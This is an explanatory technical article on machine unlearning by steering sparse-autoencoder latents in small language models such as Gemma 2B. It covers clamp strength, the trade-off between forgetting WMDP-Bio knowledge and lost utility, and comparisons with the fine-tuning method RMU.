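# Suppressing a language model's knowledge by steering sparse-autoencoder latents: steering strength, forgetting and lost utility

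## Background: sparse autoencoders and machine unlearning

Steering with sparse autoencoders can suppress a language model's knowledge of a chosen subject while the model runs, without changing its weights. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few active units out of thousands. Many of these units, called latents or features, respond to a recognisable subject such as evolutionary biology. Forcing a subject's latents to negative values can make the model fail questions on that subject. The strength of this intervention, called the steering coefficient, affects both how much the model fails and how much unrelated ability it loses. Most of the direct evidence comes from small open models such as GPT-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 1B, so the numbers may not hold for larger ones.

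### The residual stream and superposition

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a starting vector, its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a stack of layers then updates this vector. Each layer takes a linear projection of the vector as input and adds its output back to the vector. The running vector is called the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. It has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a vector that an experimenter adds at layer 3 is still there for layer 4 and later layers.

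To suppress a subject, an experimenter first has to find it in these vectors. Single neurons are unreliable for this because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The coordinates of the residual stream are no better, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

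The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction if it allows some overlap. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a little of the other active features. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, because few of them are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this by training a small network to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored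 four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in the shape of a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results from toy networks would generalise to real ones. Polysemantic neurons are also weak evidence of superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that perpendicular feature directions produce polysemantic neurons too, if they do not line up with the neurons' axes. Bricken and colleagues even found polysemantic neurons in networks they had trained to rule out superposition. SAE steering needs only that an activation vector is roughly a sum of a few meaningful directions and that there is a way to find them, so it does not depend on the full theory of superposition.

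### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE learns such directions from examples. Its encoder computes how strongly each latent fires on a token, and its decoder rebuilds the activation vector from those values. For an activation vector h:

f(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f(h) + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are learned weight matrices, b_enc and b_dec are learned constant vectors, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The vector f(h) holds one activation per latent and is much longer than h, but nearly all its entries are zero. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) was the first substantial test of SAEs for unlearning. It used an SAE with about 16,000 latents, of which about 59 were active on an average token.

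Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · S(f(h))

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. In early SAEs, such as those of Bricken's team, S is the sum of the activations (the L1 norm). In many later ones, S is the number of nonzero latents (the L0 norm). Without a penalty, the SAE could spread each vector over all its latents, and no latent would have to correspond to anything in particular. Training uses no labels. People or other language models name a latent afterwards by reading the text that activates it.

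Because the decoder is linear, one can write any activation vector out as a sum, as Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues do in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025):

h = Σ_i f_i(h) v_i + b + ε(h)

The number f_i(h) is the activation of latent i. The vector v_i is the latent's decoder direction, which is column i of W_dec. It has length 1, so a latent with an activation of 5 contributes a vector of length 5. The constant b is the decoder's bias. The last term, ε(h), is the reconstruction error vector, defined as whatever the other terms leave out of h, so the equation holds exactly. Steering replaces some of the activations f_i(h) with values the experimenter chooses, so it leaves any information about the subject in ε(h) unchanged.

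SAEs differ mainly in the function σ. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest activations and zeroes the rest. A JumpReLU SAE learns a positive threshold for each latent, zeroes values below it and leaves larger values unchanged. None of these encoders ever produces a negative activation, and a latent with zero activation adds nothing to the sum.

It is still unclear how far the labels on latents can be trusted. Some look convincing. One latent in Farrell's work fires on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation, both in general web text and in biology questions. But Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained SAEs on several standard tests. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained and tested more than 200 SAEs and found that those with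 better reconstruction and sparsity scores did not reliably perform better on practical tasks. Even when a label fits the text on which a latent fires, the model may not use the latent's direction for anything. Changing the latent and observing the model's answers is a stronger test, which is why *SAEBench* includes unlearning among its measures of SAE quality.

Training good SAEs takes a lot of computation, and for some time the SAEs for newer models often belonged to companies that kept the models private. Google DeepMind then publicly released *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a set of more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. Training them took over a fifth of the computation used for GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. A few months later, He,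 Shu and colleagues (2024) released *Llama Scope*, a set of 256 SAEs of a modified TopK type for Llama-3.1-8B. Laboratories without such resources can now download SAEs for steering, but as a result much of the evidence comes from the few models that have public SAEs. Farrell's team worked mainly with two Gemma models of about two billion parameters, which were large enough to answer many of the biology questions and small enough for quick experiments.

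### Machine unlearning

Suppressing a subject by steering is a form of machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. If D is the training data and D_forget the part to be forgotten, the ideal result is indistinguishable from a model trained only on the rest of D. Interest in unlearning grew out of privacy law. Most early methods tried to erase particular records or facts, and later work tried to remove whole domains of knowledge.

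Retraining from scratch without the forbidden data would meet the ideal by construction, but it is far too expensive for a large language model, and a developer would have to repeat it for every new request. For a diffuse subject such as hazardous biology, someone would also have to find every relevant document in the original training data. Researchers therefore settle for approximate unlearning and define the forget and retain sets more loosely. The forget set is a sample of text on the subject to be suppressed, and the retain set is text on which the model's behaviour should not change, often Wikipedia articles.

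Most approximate methods fine-tune the model's weights. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training update so that the model gets worse at predicting the forget set. Fine-tuning methods usually add a penalty for changes on the retain set, because the weights that encode the unwanted knowledge also encode other things.

SAE steering is usually compared with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method that Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). RMU draws a random unit vector u at the start of training and keeps it fixed. The forget loss is the squared distance between the model's activations at a chosen layer on forget-set text and the target c·u, averaged over tokens. Lowering this loss moves activations on the subject towards a long, meaningless vector that later layers have trouble processing. The retain loss is the squared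 distance between the new model's activations and the original model's on retain-set text. Training minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, and it changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. The two main settings are c, which sets the length of the target, and α, which sets how strongly the method protects everything else. Work on SAE steering also uses the letter c, but there experimenters clamp a latent to the value -c. The two quantities have different scales, so their values are not directly comparable.

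### The benchmarks

Li and colleagues published RMU together with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Of these, 1,273 cover biosecurity (WMDP-Bio) and 1,987 cover computer security (WMDP-Cyber). Random guessing scores about 25%. The questions serve as a proxy because they test knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge or leads up to it, and their writers removed anything experts flagged as sensitive. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge it would need to help with misuse, but a high score does not show that the model could combine what it knows into anything dangerous.

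MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is also a multiple-choice test. It covers general academic knowledge, in subjects from history and geography to computer science, and unlearning researchers use it to check what a method has damaged by accident. For TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), which Pratyush Maini and colleagues published in 2024, researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about 200 invented authors and then try to make it forget some of them. Since these authors exist nowhere else, it takes little compute to produce a model that was never trained on the ones to be forgotten, and researchers can compare the unlearned model directly with it.

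In RMU's own results on Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, WMDP-Bio accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while the MMLU average fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. However, the model also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the knowledge RMU was meant to remove. The measured damage therefore depends on which MMLU subjects an experimenter picks. Researchers still use WMDP, MMLU and RMU for comparison, for example in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a November paper on a new weight-changing method.

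### Why researchers tried steering

Fine-tuning has drawbacks that steering seemed able to avoid. RMU requires computing gradients on the forget and retain data. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes that RMU's changes can't be interpreted, because they are made to weights that have no plain meaning. RMU can also damage a model's ordinary text on related subjects. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026) gave an RMU-treated Llama-3.1-8B a harmless opening about how viruses replicate, and the model continued it with an incoherent string of short words.

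Steering needs no gradient training of the language model. An experimenter with a public SAE runs the model over the forget and retain sets once, records which latents fire on which text, and then edits the chosen latents whenever the model is in use. Someone has to train the SAE first, but many projects can share one.

Farrell's team was interested in sparse autoencoders mainly because their latents might be interpretable. They argued that seeing which latents a method changes makes it possible to be more confident that the model has lost the knowledge, not just temporarily suppressed it. Their own method weakens this argument because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Interpretable latents are still useful because an experimenter can inspect the selected latents before steering and remove any that activate on text about ordinary medicine.

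An edit to the activations is also easy to switch on and off, so a provider could apply it only to some prompts. Li and colleagues had suggested serving an unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists. With steering, one set of weights could serve both groups. But anyone who holds the weights can also switch the edit off, so Farrell and colleagues saw a use for it where people can reach a model only through its provider's interface.

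## What a steering coefficient does to the residual stream

"Steering" can refer to several edits, and the steering coefficient means something different in each. A coefficient of 20 may be an amount to add to a latent's activation, a value to set it to, or a factor to multiply it by. Each edit replaces the activation f_i of a chosen latent with a new value f'_i, which is equivalent to adding a vector to the residual stream.

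### From an edited latent to a moved vector

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the procedure step by step. The experimenter encodes the activation vector h and computes the reconstruction error ε(h). The experimenter then changes the activations of the chosen latents, decodes the result and adds the error back:

h' = Σ_i f'_i v_i + b + ε(h)

The original vector has the same form, with f_i in place of f'_i. Subtracting one from the other cancels the bias, the error and every latent that the experimenter left alone, which leaves

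h' = h + Σ_i (f'_i − f_i) v_i

The push on latent i is f'_i − f_i, the change in its activation. If the decoder direction v_i has length 1, the residual stream moves along v_i by this amount, and a negative push moves it in the opposite direction. The operations differ in the size of the push and in whether it depends on the latent's natural activation (the value the encoder computed).

| Operation | New activation f'_i | Push f'_i − f_i | Dependence on natural activation |
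|---|---|---|---|
| Adding α times the decoder direction | f_i + α | α | None |
| Multiplying by a constant m | m·f_i | (m − 1)·f_i | Proportional |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −f_i | Proportional |
| Clamping to a fixed value −c | −c | −(c + f_i) | Small when c is large |
| Clamping to −k times the latent's maximum M_i | −k·M_i | −(k·M_i + f_i) | Small when k·M_i is large |
| Graded damping with a weight w_i between 0 and 1 | w_i·f_i | −(1 − w_i)·f_i | Proportional |

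Addition is the simplest operation because it needs only the decoder direction. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) used it on Gemma 2 2B in *Control Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small network to pick one latent for each generated token, then added that latent's decoder direction, multiplied by a coefficient c, to the residual stream. The amount added did not depend on how strongly the latent was already firing, so a negative coefficient does not guarantee that a latent ends up below zero. For example, adding −20 to a latent that fires at 30 would leave it at 10.

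Multiplying a latent's activation by a coefficient leaves an inactive latent at zero and changes strongly active latents the most. Zero ablation is multiplication by zero. Farrell and colleagues tried negative multipliers, which flip an activation's sign and scale its size. They chose instead to clamp activations to a fixed negative value because this suppressed about as much knowledge with fewer side effects, especially when they steered several latents at once.

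Experimenters also differ in where they apply a clamp. Farrell and colleagues use static clamping, which sets a latent to −c only on tokens where it fires and leaves it at zero elsewhere. Jørgensen and Hansen, who wanted to bring topics into a model's answers rather than suppress them, clamp the latent on every token, including the start-of-text marker. Where the latent doesn't fire, their clamp is equivalent to plain addition.

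Clamping each latent to a multiple of its maximum activation scales the push to that latent's natural range, but the maximum depends on the text that the experimenter samples. Farrell's latent for natural selection and mutation reached 10.88 on 176,000 tokens of WMDP-Bio text and 2.6 on the same amount of web text. With k = 2, the clamp would be −21.76 based on the first sample and −5.2 based on the second. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) also searches over multiples of each latent's largest activation, but applies the push only at the last token of the prompt.

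In graded damping, the coefficient controls how quickly the edit shrinks an activation. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, subtract each latent's mean activation on the retain set from its mean on the forget set. They select the latents with the largest differences and rescale those differences to run from 0 to 1. A latent with rescaled contrast c̃_i then gets the weight

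w_i = exp(−α·c̃_i)

With their value of α = 4, the lowest-ranked selected latent has a weight of 1 and keeps its full activation, while the highest-ranked has a weight of about 0.018 and keeps less than 2% of its activation. A larger α brings the weights closer to zero but never below it, so damping can at most approach zero ablation.

Suppose the natural-selection latent fires at 10.88, its decoder direction has length 1, and an experimenter clamps it to −20. The residual stream then moves 30.88 units against the latent's direction, because −20 − 10.88 = −30.88. The first 10.88 units remove the latent's contribution, and the other 20 make that contribution negative. Zero ablation would move the residual stream only 10.88 units, and the strongest damping weight would move it 10.68.

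On a token where the same latent fires at 0.1, the clamp still moves the state 20.1 units, while multiplying by −2 would move it 0.3. With a clamp at −500, the shifts for tokens with activations of 0.1 and 10.88 differ by about 2%, so the encoder does little except determine which tokens are affected. Farrell and colleagues suggest that the encoder may be acting as a classifier for the unwanted subject.

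### Several latents at once

When an experimenter steers several latents, the pushes add as vectors. Write d_i for the push on latent i. If the decoder directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the total distance follows from Pythagoras's theorem:

‖h' − h‖ = √(Σ_i d_i²)

Ten perpendicular latents with pushes of 20 each therefore move the state about 63 units, not 200. An SAE has far more latents than the residual stream has dimensions, however, so its decoder directions cannot all be perpendicular. The general formula has an extra term for each pair:

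‖h' − h‖² = Σ_i d_i² + 2 Σ_{i<j} d_i d_j (v_i · v_j)

The product v_i · v_j is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If every pair among the ten latents has a cosine of 0.1, the total distance rises to about 87 units, and with a cosine of 0.5 it rises to about 148. Equal pushes on two latents with opposite directions cancel.

Overlap also changes how far the state moves along each steered latent's direction. Along v_i, the state moves by d_i plus d_j(v_i · v_j) for every other steered latent j. In the example with a cosine of 0.1, pushes of −20 move the state 38 units against each steered latent's direction. The state also moves along the directions of unsteered latents that overlap with the steered ones, which is one way steering can cause side effects.

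The number of latents can matter as much as the coefficient. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), joint steering adds up the unit decoder directions of a set of latents and multiplies the sum by a single coefficient c, so a larger set usually moves the residual stream further at the same c. With static clamping, the total change also varies from token to token, because only the selected latents that fire on a token contribute to it.

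### Why the reconstruction error has to go back in

The autoencoder's reconstruction error, ε(h), cancels out of the displacement formula only if the experimenter adds it back after decoding. Otherwise the model continues from h' − ε(h), which changes the residual stream even at tokens where no selected latent fires.

Replacing Gemma-2-2B's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raises the model's loss even without steering. Farrell and colleagues measured a rise of 0.86 on about 409,000 tokens of web text, and a rise of 0.89 for the instruction-tuned version. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so a rise of 0.86 means that this probability falls, on a typical token, to about 42% of what it was.

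Other SAEs raise the loss much less. On Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAEs, the page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists a loss of 3.05 with the layer-12 reconstruction and 2.94 without it. For layer 9 of Gemma-2-9B, the site lists 2.83 and 2.80. These tests used different text and SAEs from Farrell's, so they do not explain why Farrell's figures are so much higher, but they show that the effect of leaving out the error has to be measured for each SAE.

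The error vector can be long even when the loss barely changes. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the average activation vector is 149 units long and the average reconstruction is 138, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. By the law of cosines, the error is then about 58 units long, nearly twice the displacement in the natural-selection example. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), predictions from the outputs of SAEs on earlier components explained only up to about 10% of the total error in Gemma 2 9B. An experimenter who discards the error therefore does not know what else the model is losing.

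Hatua and colleagues pass the decoded vector on to the rest of the model and describe no step that restores the reconstruction error. They compare the result with the original, unedited model, so some of the added loss they report, on both forget and retain text, may come from poor reconstruction rather than from damping.

### Units and comparisons

A steering push has the same units as the activations, so how much it matters depends on the length of the activation vector. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that researchers usually report coefficients in raw units, without adjusting for the model.

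The typical length, or norm, of a residual stream vector varies widely between models. *Steering grids* reports mean norms of about 1,577 for a Qwen model, 772 for a Gemma model and 35 for a Llama model at the layers it steers, so its coefficients go up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively. At matched layers, *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) found norms 4.8 to 20.1 times larger in GPT-J and Pythia, two older open models, than in Llama.

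*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) used α = 5 for Llama-3.1-8B and α = 100 for Gemma-2-9B to change the language the models wrote in. Here α multiplies the difference between the mean latent activations for one language and those for all the others. That difference can involve many latents at once, so neither value is a distance along one latent's direction.

Norms also grow with depth. In a 46-layer Gemma model, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) measured a mean norm of about 940 at layer 0, 3,300 at layer 12 and 42,900 at the final layer. Relative to the activation, the same coefficient would be about 46 times larger at layer 0 than at the final layer. Cho and colleagues found that steering early layers of Gemma 2 2B with large coefficients hurt performance, which they attribute to the growth in norm.

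How far a given change in activation moves the state also depends on the SAE. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemma Scope gives every decoder direction a length of 1, whereas Llama Scope uses a different convention. A direction of length 2 moves the state twice as far as a direction of length 1 for the same change in activation.

Gemma-2-2B's residual-stream norm of 149 at layer 12 can be used to judge how large a clamp is. Farrell and colleagues steered this model at layer 3, where the norm is probably smaller. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that the model's norm grows by a factor of about 1.077 per layer over the range it analysed. Extending that rate back from layer 12 gives a rough estimate of 76 at layer 3, though the norm may grow at a different rate in the early layers.

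| Clamp value | Fraction of the norm at layer 12 (149, measured) | Fraction of the norm at layer 3 (about 76, extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| −100 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| −500 | 3.4 | 6.5 |

The fractions are for a single latent with a natural activation close to zero. They matter because Gemma 2's layers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before processing it. If the added vector is perpendicular to the original and r times as long, rescaling shrinks the original content to 1/√(1 + r²) of its usual size. At layer 12, a clamp of −20 leaves 99% of it, −100 leaves 83% and −500 leaves 29%. So a very strong clamp on one latent can weaken everything else the residual stream carries at that token.

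A mean norm is a fair guide if norms do not vary much within a layer. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured norms at the last token of several thousand question-and-answer pairs and found that, in Gemma-2-2B, their standard deviation was 5% to 13% of the mean, depending on the layer. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found more variation in Gemma models than in Llama or Qwen models at most layers. Norms can differ even more between parts of a text. The Qwen model in *Steering grids* had a mean norm of 1,577 on prompts but only about 840 on generated text, so a fixed coefficient was nearly twice as strong, relative to the activation, during generation.

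One remedy is to set the strength as a fraction of the residual stream's norm. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) adds α‖h‖ times a unit vector, with α between 0 and 1, so a given α produces a push of the same relative size at every layer and in every model. Pushes of the same relative size can still have different effects. The 58-unit reconstruction error at layer 12 is 39% of the norm and adds only 0.11 to the loss. A push of the same length in another direction could do far more harm, or less.

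Latents within one SAE also need different strengths. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) tried scales from 30 to 300 on Gemma 2 2B and found none that suited every latent, although a single scale had been enough for the older Gemma 1 2B. Jørgensen and Hansen likewise chose a separate value for each latent, between 100 and 575. Adjusting the coefficient to the norm at every token does not always help. Cho's team got 41.4% accuracy this way on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 55.7% for a fixed coefficient. But they had used the fixed coefficient to train the network that picks latents, which put the adjusted coefficient at a disadvantage.

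### Negative activations

Clamping a latent to −20 gives it a value that its encoder can never produce, so the decoder was never trained on negative activations. Because the decoder is linear, it still maps a negative activation to a vector, but the latent's label doesn't describe what that vector means. For example, a natural-selection latent clamped to −20 does not represent the opposite of natural selection.

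Steering a latent with a negative coefficient may still produce a vector that is ordinary for the language model. The residual stream can move either way along a latent's direction, and another latent may point almost exactly the opposite way. If latents i and j have directions v_j = −v_i, steering latent i by −20 has the same effect as steering latent j by +20.

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that conventional SAEs create such pairs. Some concepts have two poles, such as male and female, and an SAE without negative activations must use a separate latent for each pole or lose one. Their SAE instead keeps the K activations with the largest absolute values, positive or negative. One of its latents fires positively on "man" and negatively on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

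Zhu and colleagues also compared the two designs by steering layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B to resist harmful requests. The model's score on HarmBench, a safety test, rose from 19.0 to 69.5 with a JumpReLU SAE and to 70.2 with signed latents. MMLU accuracy fell from 52.2% to 48.8% with the JumpReLU SAE, but only to 51.3% with signed latents. So some directions seem to have a useful negative side. But this only weakly supports negative clamping as a way to suppress knowledge, because a signed SAE learns from data what its negative activations mean, whereas clamping gives a conventional latent negative values it never had in training. A subject such as evolutionary biology also has no obvious opposite.

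A large clamp of either sign can push the model into a state it doesn't normally reach. In Farrell's samples, the natural-selection latent never fired above 10.88, so a clamp of −20 is nearly twice as far from zero as its highest natural value. A big enough push in any direction might make the model fail. To test this, Farrell and colleagues kept the original latents as triggers but clamped randomly chosen latents in their place. On Gemma-2-2B, this suppressed much less of the biology knowledge and added more loss on web text, so the original latents' directions mattered. On the older Gemma 2B, the random directions suppressed the knowledge just as well, which suggests that general disruption may account for much of the effect in that model.

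## Why setting a latent to zero is often not enough

Setting a latent to zero removes everything it adds to the residual stream. If a model depended on that latent for its knowledge of a subject, zeroing it should make the model fail questions on the subject. When Farrell and colleagues tried this on a biology question, the answer did not change. They had to push the latent far below zero before the model chose a wrong option. Setting the latent to a negative value may cancel information about the subject that zeroing leaves in place, or it may disrupt the later layers so badly that they can't use information that is still there.

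### One latent and one question

Farrell's team ran the experiment on the instruction-tuned version of the older Gemma 2B, which has 18 layers. They trained an SAE with about 16,000 latents on the residual stream at layer 9, using 120 million tokens of web text. An average of about 20 latents were active per token. They picked latent 9163, the natural-selection latent from the earlier examples, and a WMDP-Bio question that activates it.

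The question is why it matters that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living close to people. The correct answer, option A, is that human activity exerts selective pressure, which makes bats more likely to carry resistant bacteria. Option C is that captive bats catch infections more easily because they have less resistance to antibiotics. The team clamped the latent to values between 0 and −200 and recorded the probability the model gave to each option. They also measured how much each clamp increased the loss on 50,000 tokens of web text.

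| Clamp value | Answer to the question | Loss added on web text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A still above 0.99 | Very small |
| 0 to −5 | Very little change | Very small |
| −10 to −15 | A begins to fall and C rises to match | Very small |
| −18 to −20 | C above 0.99 | Very small |
| Beyond −20 | Roughly constant | Rises by several orders of magnitude, but from a very low level |

No clamp value down to −30 lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions. So between about −20 and −30, the model failed the biology question without any measured loss of other academic knowledge.

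The team also put the four options in all 24 possible orders, and the clamp made the model answer incorrectly in 19 of them. Guessing would give the right answer in about 6 orders, so 5 correct answers is close to chance. But a guessing model would not give option C a probability above 0.99. Farrell and colleagues point out that an intervention might destroy knowledge, which should lead to guessing, or replace it with other information, which should lead to a consistent wrong answer. They leave open which is easier to achieve or more desirable. With other latents and questions, the number of orders the model got wrong ranged from 2 to 24.

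As a control, the team clamped randomly chosen latents that also fire on this prompt. Some had no effect on the answer, and others made the model fail but caused large side effects. Only latents related to biology suppressed the answer with few side effects.

Farrell and colleagues cite this experiment to support their general conclusion that zeroing latents is ineffective, but it covers only one latent and one question. The latent fires mainly on the text of option A, so the clamp mostly changes how the model represents the correct option rather than the question. The model may have rejected option A because its text no longer made sense, and then chosen the best of the remaining three. It could therefore have switched confidently to C without losing any knowledge about bats or antibiotics.

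### How the effect grows with the push

Zeroing may fail simply because it is a small change. Muhamed and colleagues use a simple model of a latent's influence to justify their way of selecting latents, and it also gives a rough idea of how much more a negative clamp does. Suppose an experimenter sets a latent to the value a on an input x. The model's outputs, such as the scores (logits) it gives to possible next tokens, form a vector Y. Muhamed and colleagues assume that Y follows a normal distribution:

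Y ~ N(b(x) + a·u, σ²I)

Here b(x) is the average output when the latent is zero, u is the change in output for each unit of activation, and σ is a fixed amount of noise. Clamping a latent from its natural activation f to −c moves the average output by (f + c) times the length of u. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is then

D = (f + c)² · ‖u‖² / (2σ²)

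The effect of clamping a latent grows with the square of the distance its activation moves. Zeroing a latent with activation f moves it by f, while clamping it to −c moves it by f + c, so clamping has (1 + c/f)² times the effect of zeroing. For a latent that fires at 3, the squared displacement is 3² = 9 for zeroing and 23² = 529 for clamping to −20, about 59 times as much.

| Natural activation | Squared displacement at 0 | At −5 | At −20 |
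|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36 | 441 |
| 3 | 9 | 64 | 529 |
| 10.88 | 118 | 252 | 954 |

Compared with zeroing a latent, clamping it to a negative value increases the effect proportionally most on tokens where the latent fires weakly, many of which may be in harmless text. For example, latent 9163's activation peaks at 10.88 on biology text and 2.6 on web text. At these peaks, zeroing affects the biology text about 17.5 times as much as the web text, but clamping to −20 affects it only about 1.9 times as much. A strong clamp is therefore less selective among tokens where the latent fires, and its effect stays concentrated on the subject mainly because the latent rarely fires elsewhere.

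The formula assumes that the outputs respond linearly to the latent, with the same u and σ in every context. It also assumes that the experimenter can change one latent while the others and the reconstruction error stay fixed, that this error is small, and that the latents are independent enough that their interactions don't matter. Muhamed and colleagues assume linearity only between zero and the latent's natural activation. A clamp at −20 is outside that range, so applying the formula there is extrapolation.

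The extrapolation gets worse as c grows, partly because of the rescaling in Gemma 2's layers. A perpendicular push r times as long as the original vector makes up r/√(1 + r²) of the rescaled vector. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, changing the clamp from −20 to −500 makes the push 25 times as long, but its share of the rescaled vector rises about sevenfold, from 0.13 to 0.96. The squared effect would therefore grow about 52 times instead of 625 (25²) times. Beyond −500, the share can hardly rise further.

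The formula can also underestimate the effect. For a latent that fires at 3, it predicts that changing the setting from −20 to −200 makes the effect about 78 times as large. Farrell's team saw the added loss rise by several orders of magnitude over that range. The ratio of two very small losses is imprecise, but this result suggests that large pushes can do more damage than the formula predicts.

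A smoothly growing effect can still change the answer suddenly, because probabilities barely move while one option is far ahead. Suppose option A's logit is 15 above option C's when the latent is set to zero, and each further unit of negative clamping reduces the gap by 1. If only these two options matter, the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), which is above 0.999 at −5, about 0.993 at −10, 0.5 at −15 and 0.007 at −20. This is close to what Farrell's team observed. Zeroing could therefore reduce the correct answer's lead without visibly changing its probability. But Farrell and colleagues report that the logits also began to shift only between −10 and −15, so they probably don't change linearly even at these moderate strengths.

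The formula gives only how much the outputs change. Clamping an unrelated latent with a large u would change them just as much, so we can't tell from the formula whether a clamp suppresses biology knowledge in particular or damages the model's processing in general.

### Cancelling information or disrupting computation

The cancellation explanation assumes that several latents, and perhaps the reconstruction error, share the information about a subject. It also assumes that later layers read this information along some direction w, to which all of these parts contribute. The strength of the signal that they read is then

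s = f_i (v_i · w) + R

where f_i is the activation of the chosen latent, v_i is its decoder direction, and R is the contribution of everything else. Zeroing the latent removes the first term and leaves R. Clamping it to −c leaves R − c(v_i · w), which is zero when c = R/(v_i · w).

For example, suppose the latent fires at 3, v_i · w is 0.5 and R is 8.5, so the signal is 10. Zeroing the latent lowers the signal only to 8.5, while clamping it at −17 brings the signal to zero. If the model needs a positive signal to answer correctly, it can still do so after zeroing but not after clamping. If this explanation is right, the direction of the push should matter a lot. Zeroing all the latents that contribute to the signal should also remove it, except for any part in the reconstruction error. But even a perfect cancellation would not erase the information from the residual stream, because the other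 latents would keep their activations. A layer that reads along a different direction might still detect the subject.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary SAEs do not give a narrow subject its own latent. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) studied activations in a small Qwen model that they had fine-tuned on TOFU's invented authors. They found the three directions along which activations on other text varied most and removed them from the activations on the authors to be forgotten. The variance along the three largest-variance directions that remained was about 329 times smaller than along the three they had removed. An SAE trained only to reconstruct activations gains more from modelling the large background variation, so it may blend information about one author into broader latents. This argument concerns what the training objective rewards and does not prove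 what a trained SAE does. It may also apply less to a broad subject such as evolution.

According to the disruption explanation, the latent mainly serves to detect the subject. When the SAE's encoder detects it, the clamp adds a vector so large that later layers can't process the result, and the model fails at whatever it was doing on those tokens. The clamp doesn't have to cancel any information about the subject. Setting the latent to zero fails because it moves the residual stream too little to take it outside its normal range. If so, adding a large enough vector in any direction should also work.

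The fine-tuning method RMU seems to work largely by disrupting the model. Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai found in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024) that it mostly fills the residual stream with "junk" when the text is hazardous. Removing the junk restored most of the model's coherence and a significant part of its hazardous knowledge. When Farrell's team applied RMU to Gemma 2B, the model chose option A on 62% of questions, compared with 25% before. Losing only biology knowledge would not obviously cause such a strong bias toward one letter.

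Farrell's test used random decoder directions but let the original latents decide which tokens to change, so it isolates the effect of direction. On Gemma-2-2B, the random directions worked much less well. At large clamps, the random and original pushes were almost equally long, so disruption by length alone can't explain the difference, which must come mainly from direction. This result fits cancellation, but it could also arise if later layers were more sensitive to the original directions when processing biology text.

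On the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well. This is consistent with the earlier control on the same model. Clamping other latents that fire on the bat question, which changed both the detector and the direction, produced either no suppression or large side effects. When the team kept the detector and changed only the direction, suppression still worked. In this model, then, which tokens the clamp changed seems to have mattered more than which way it pushed them.

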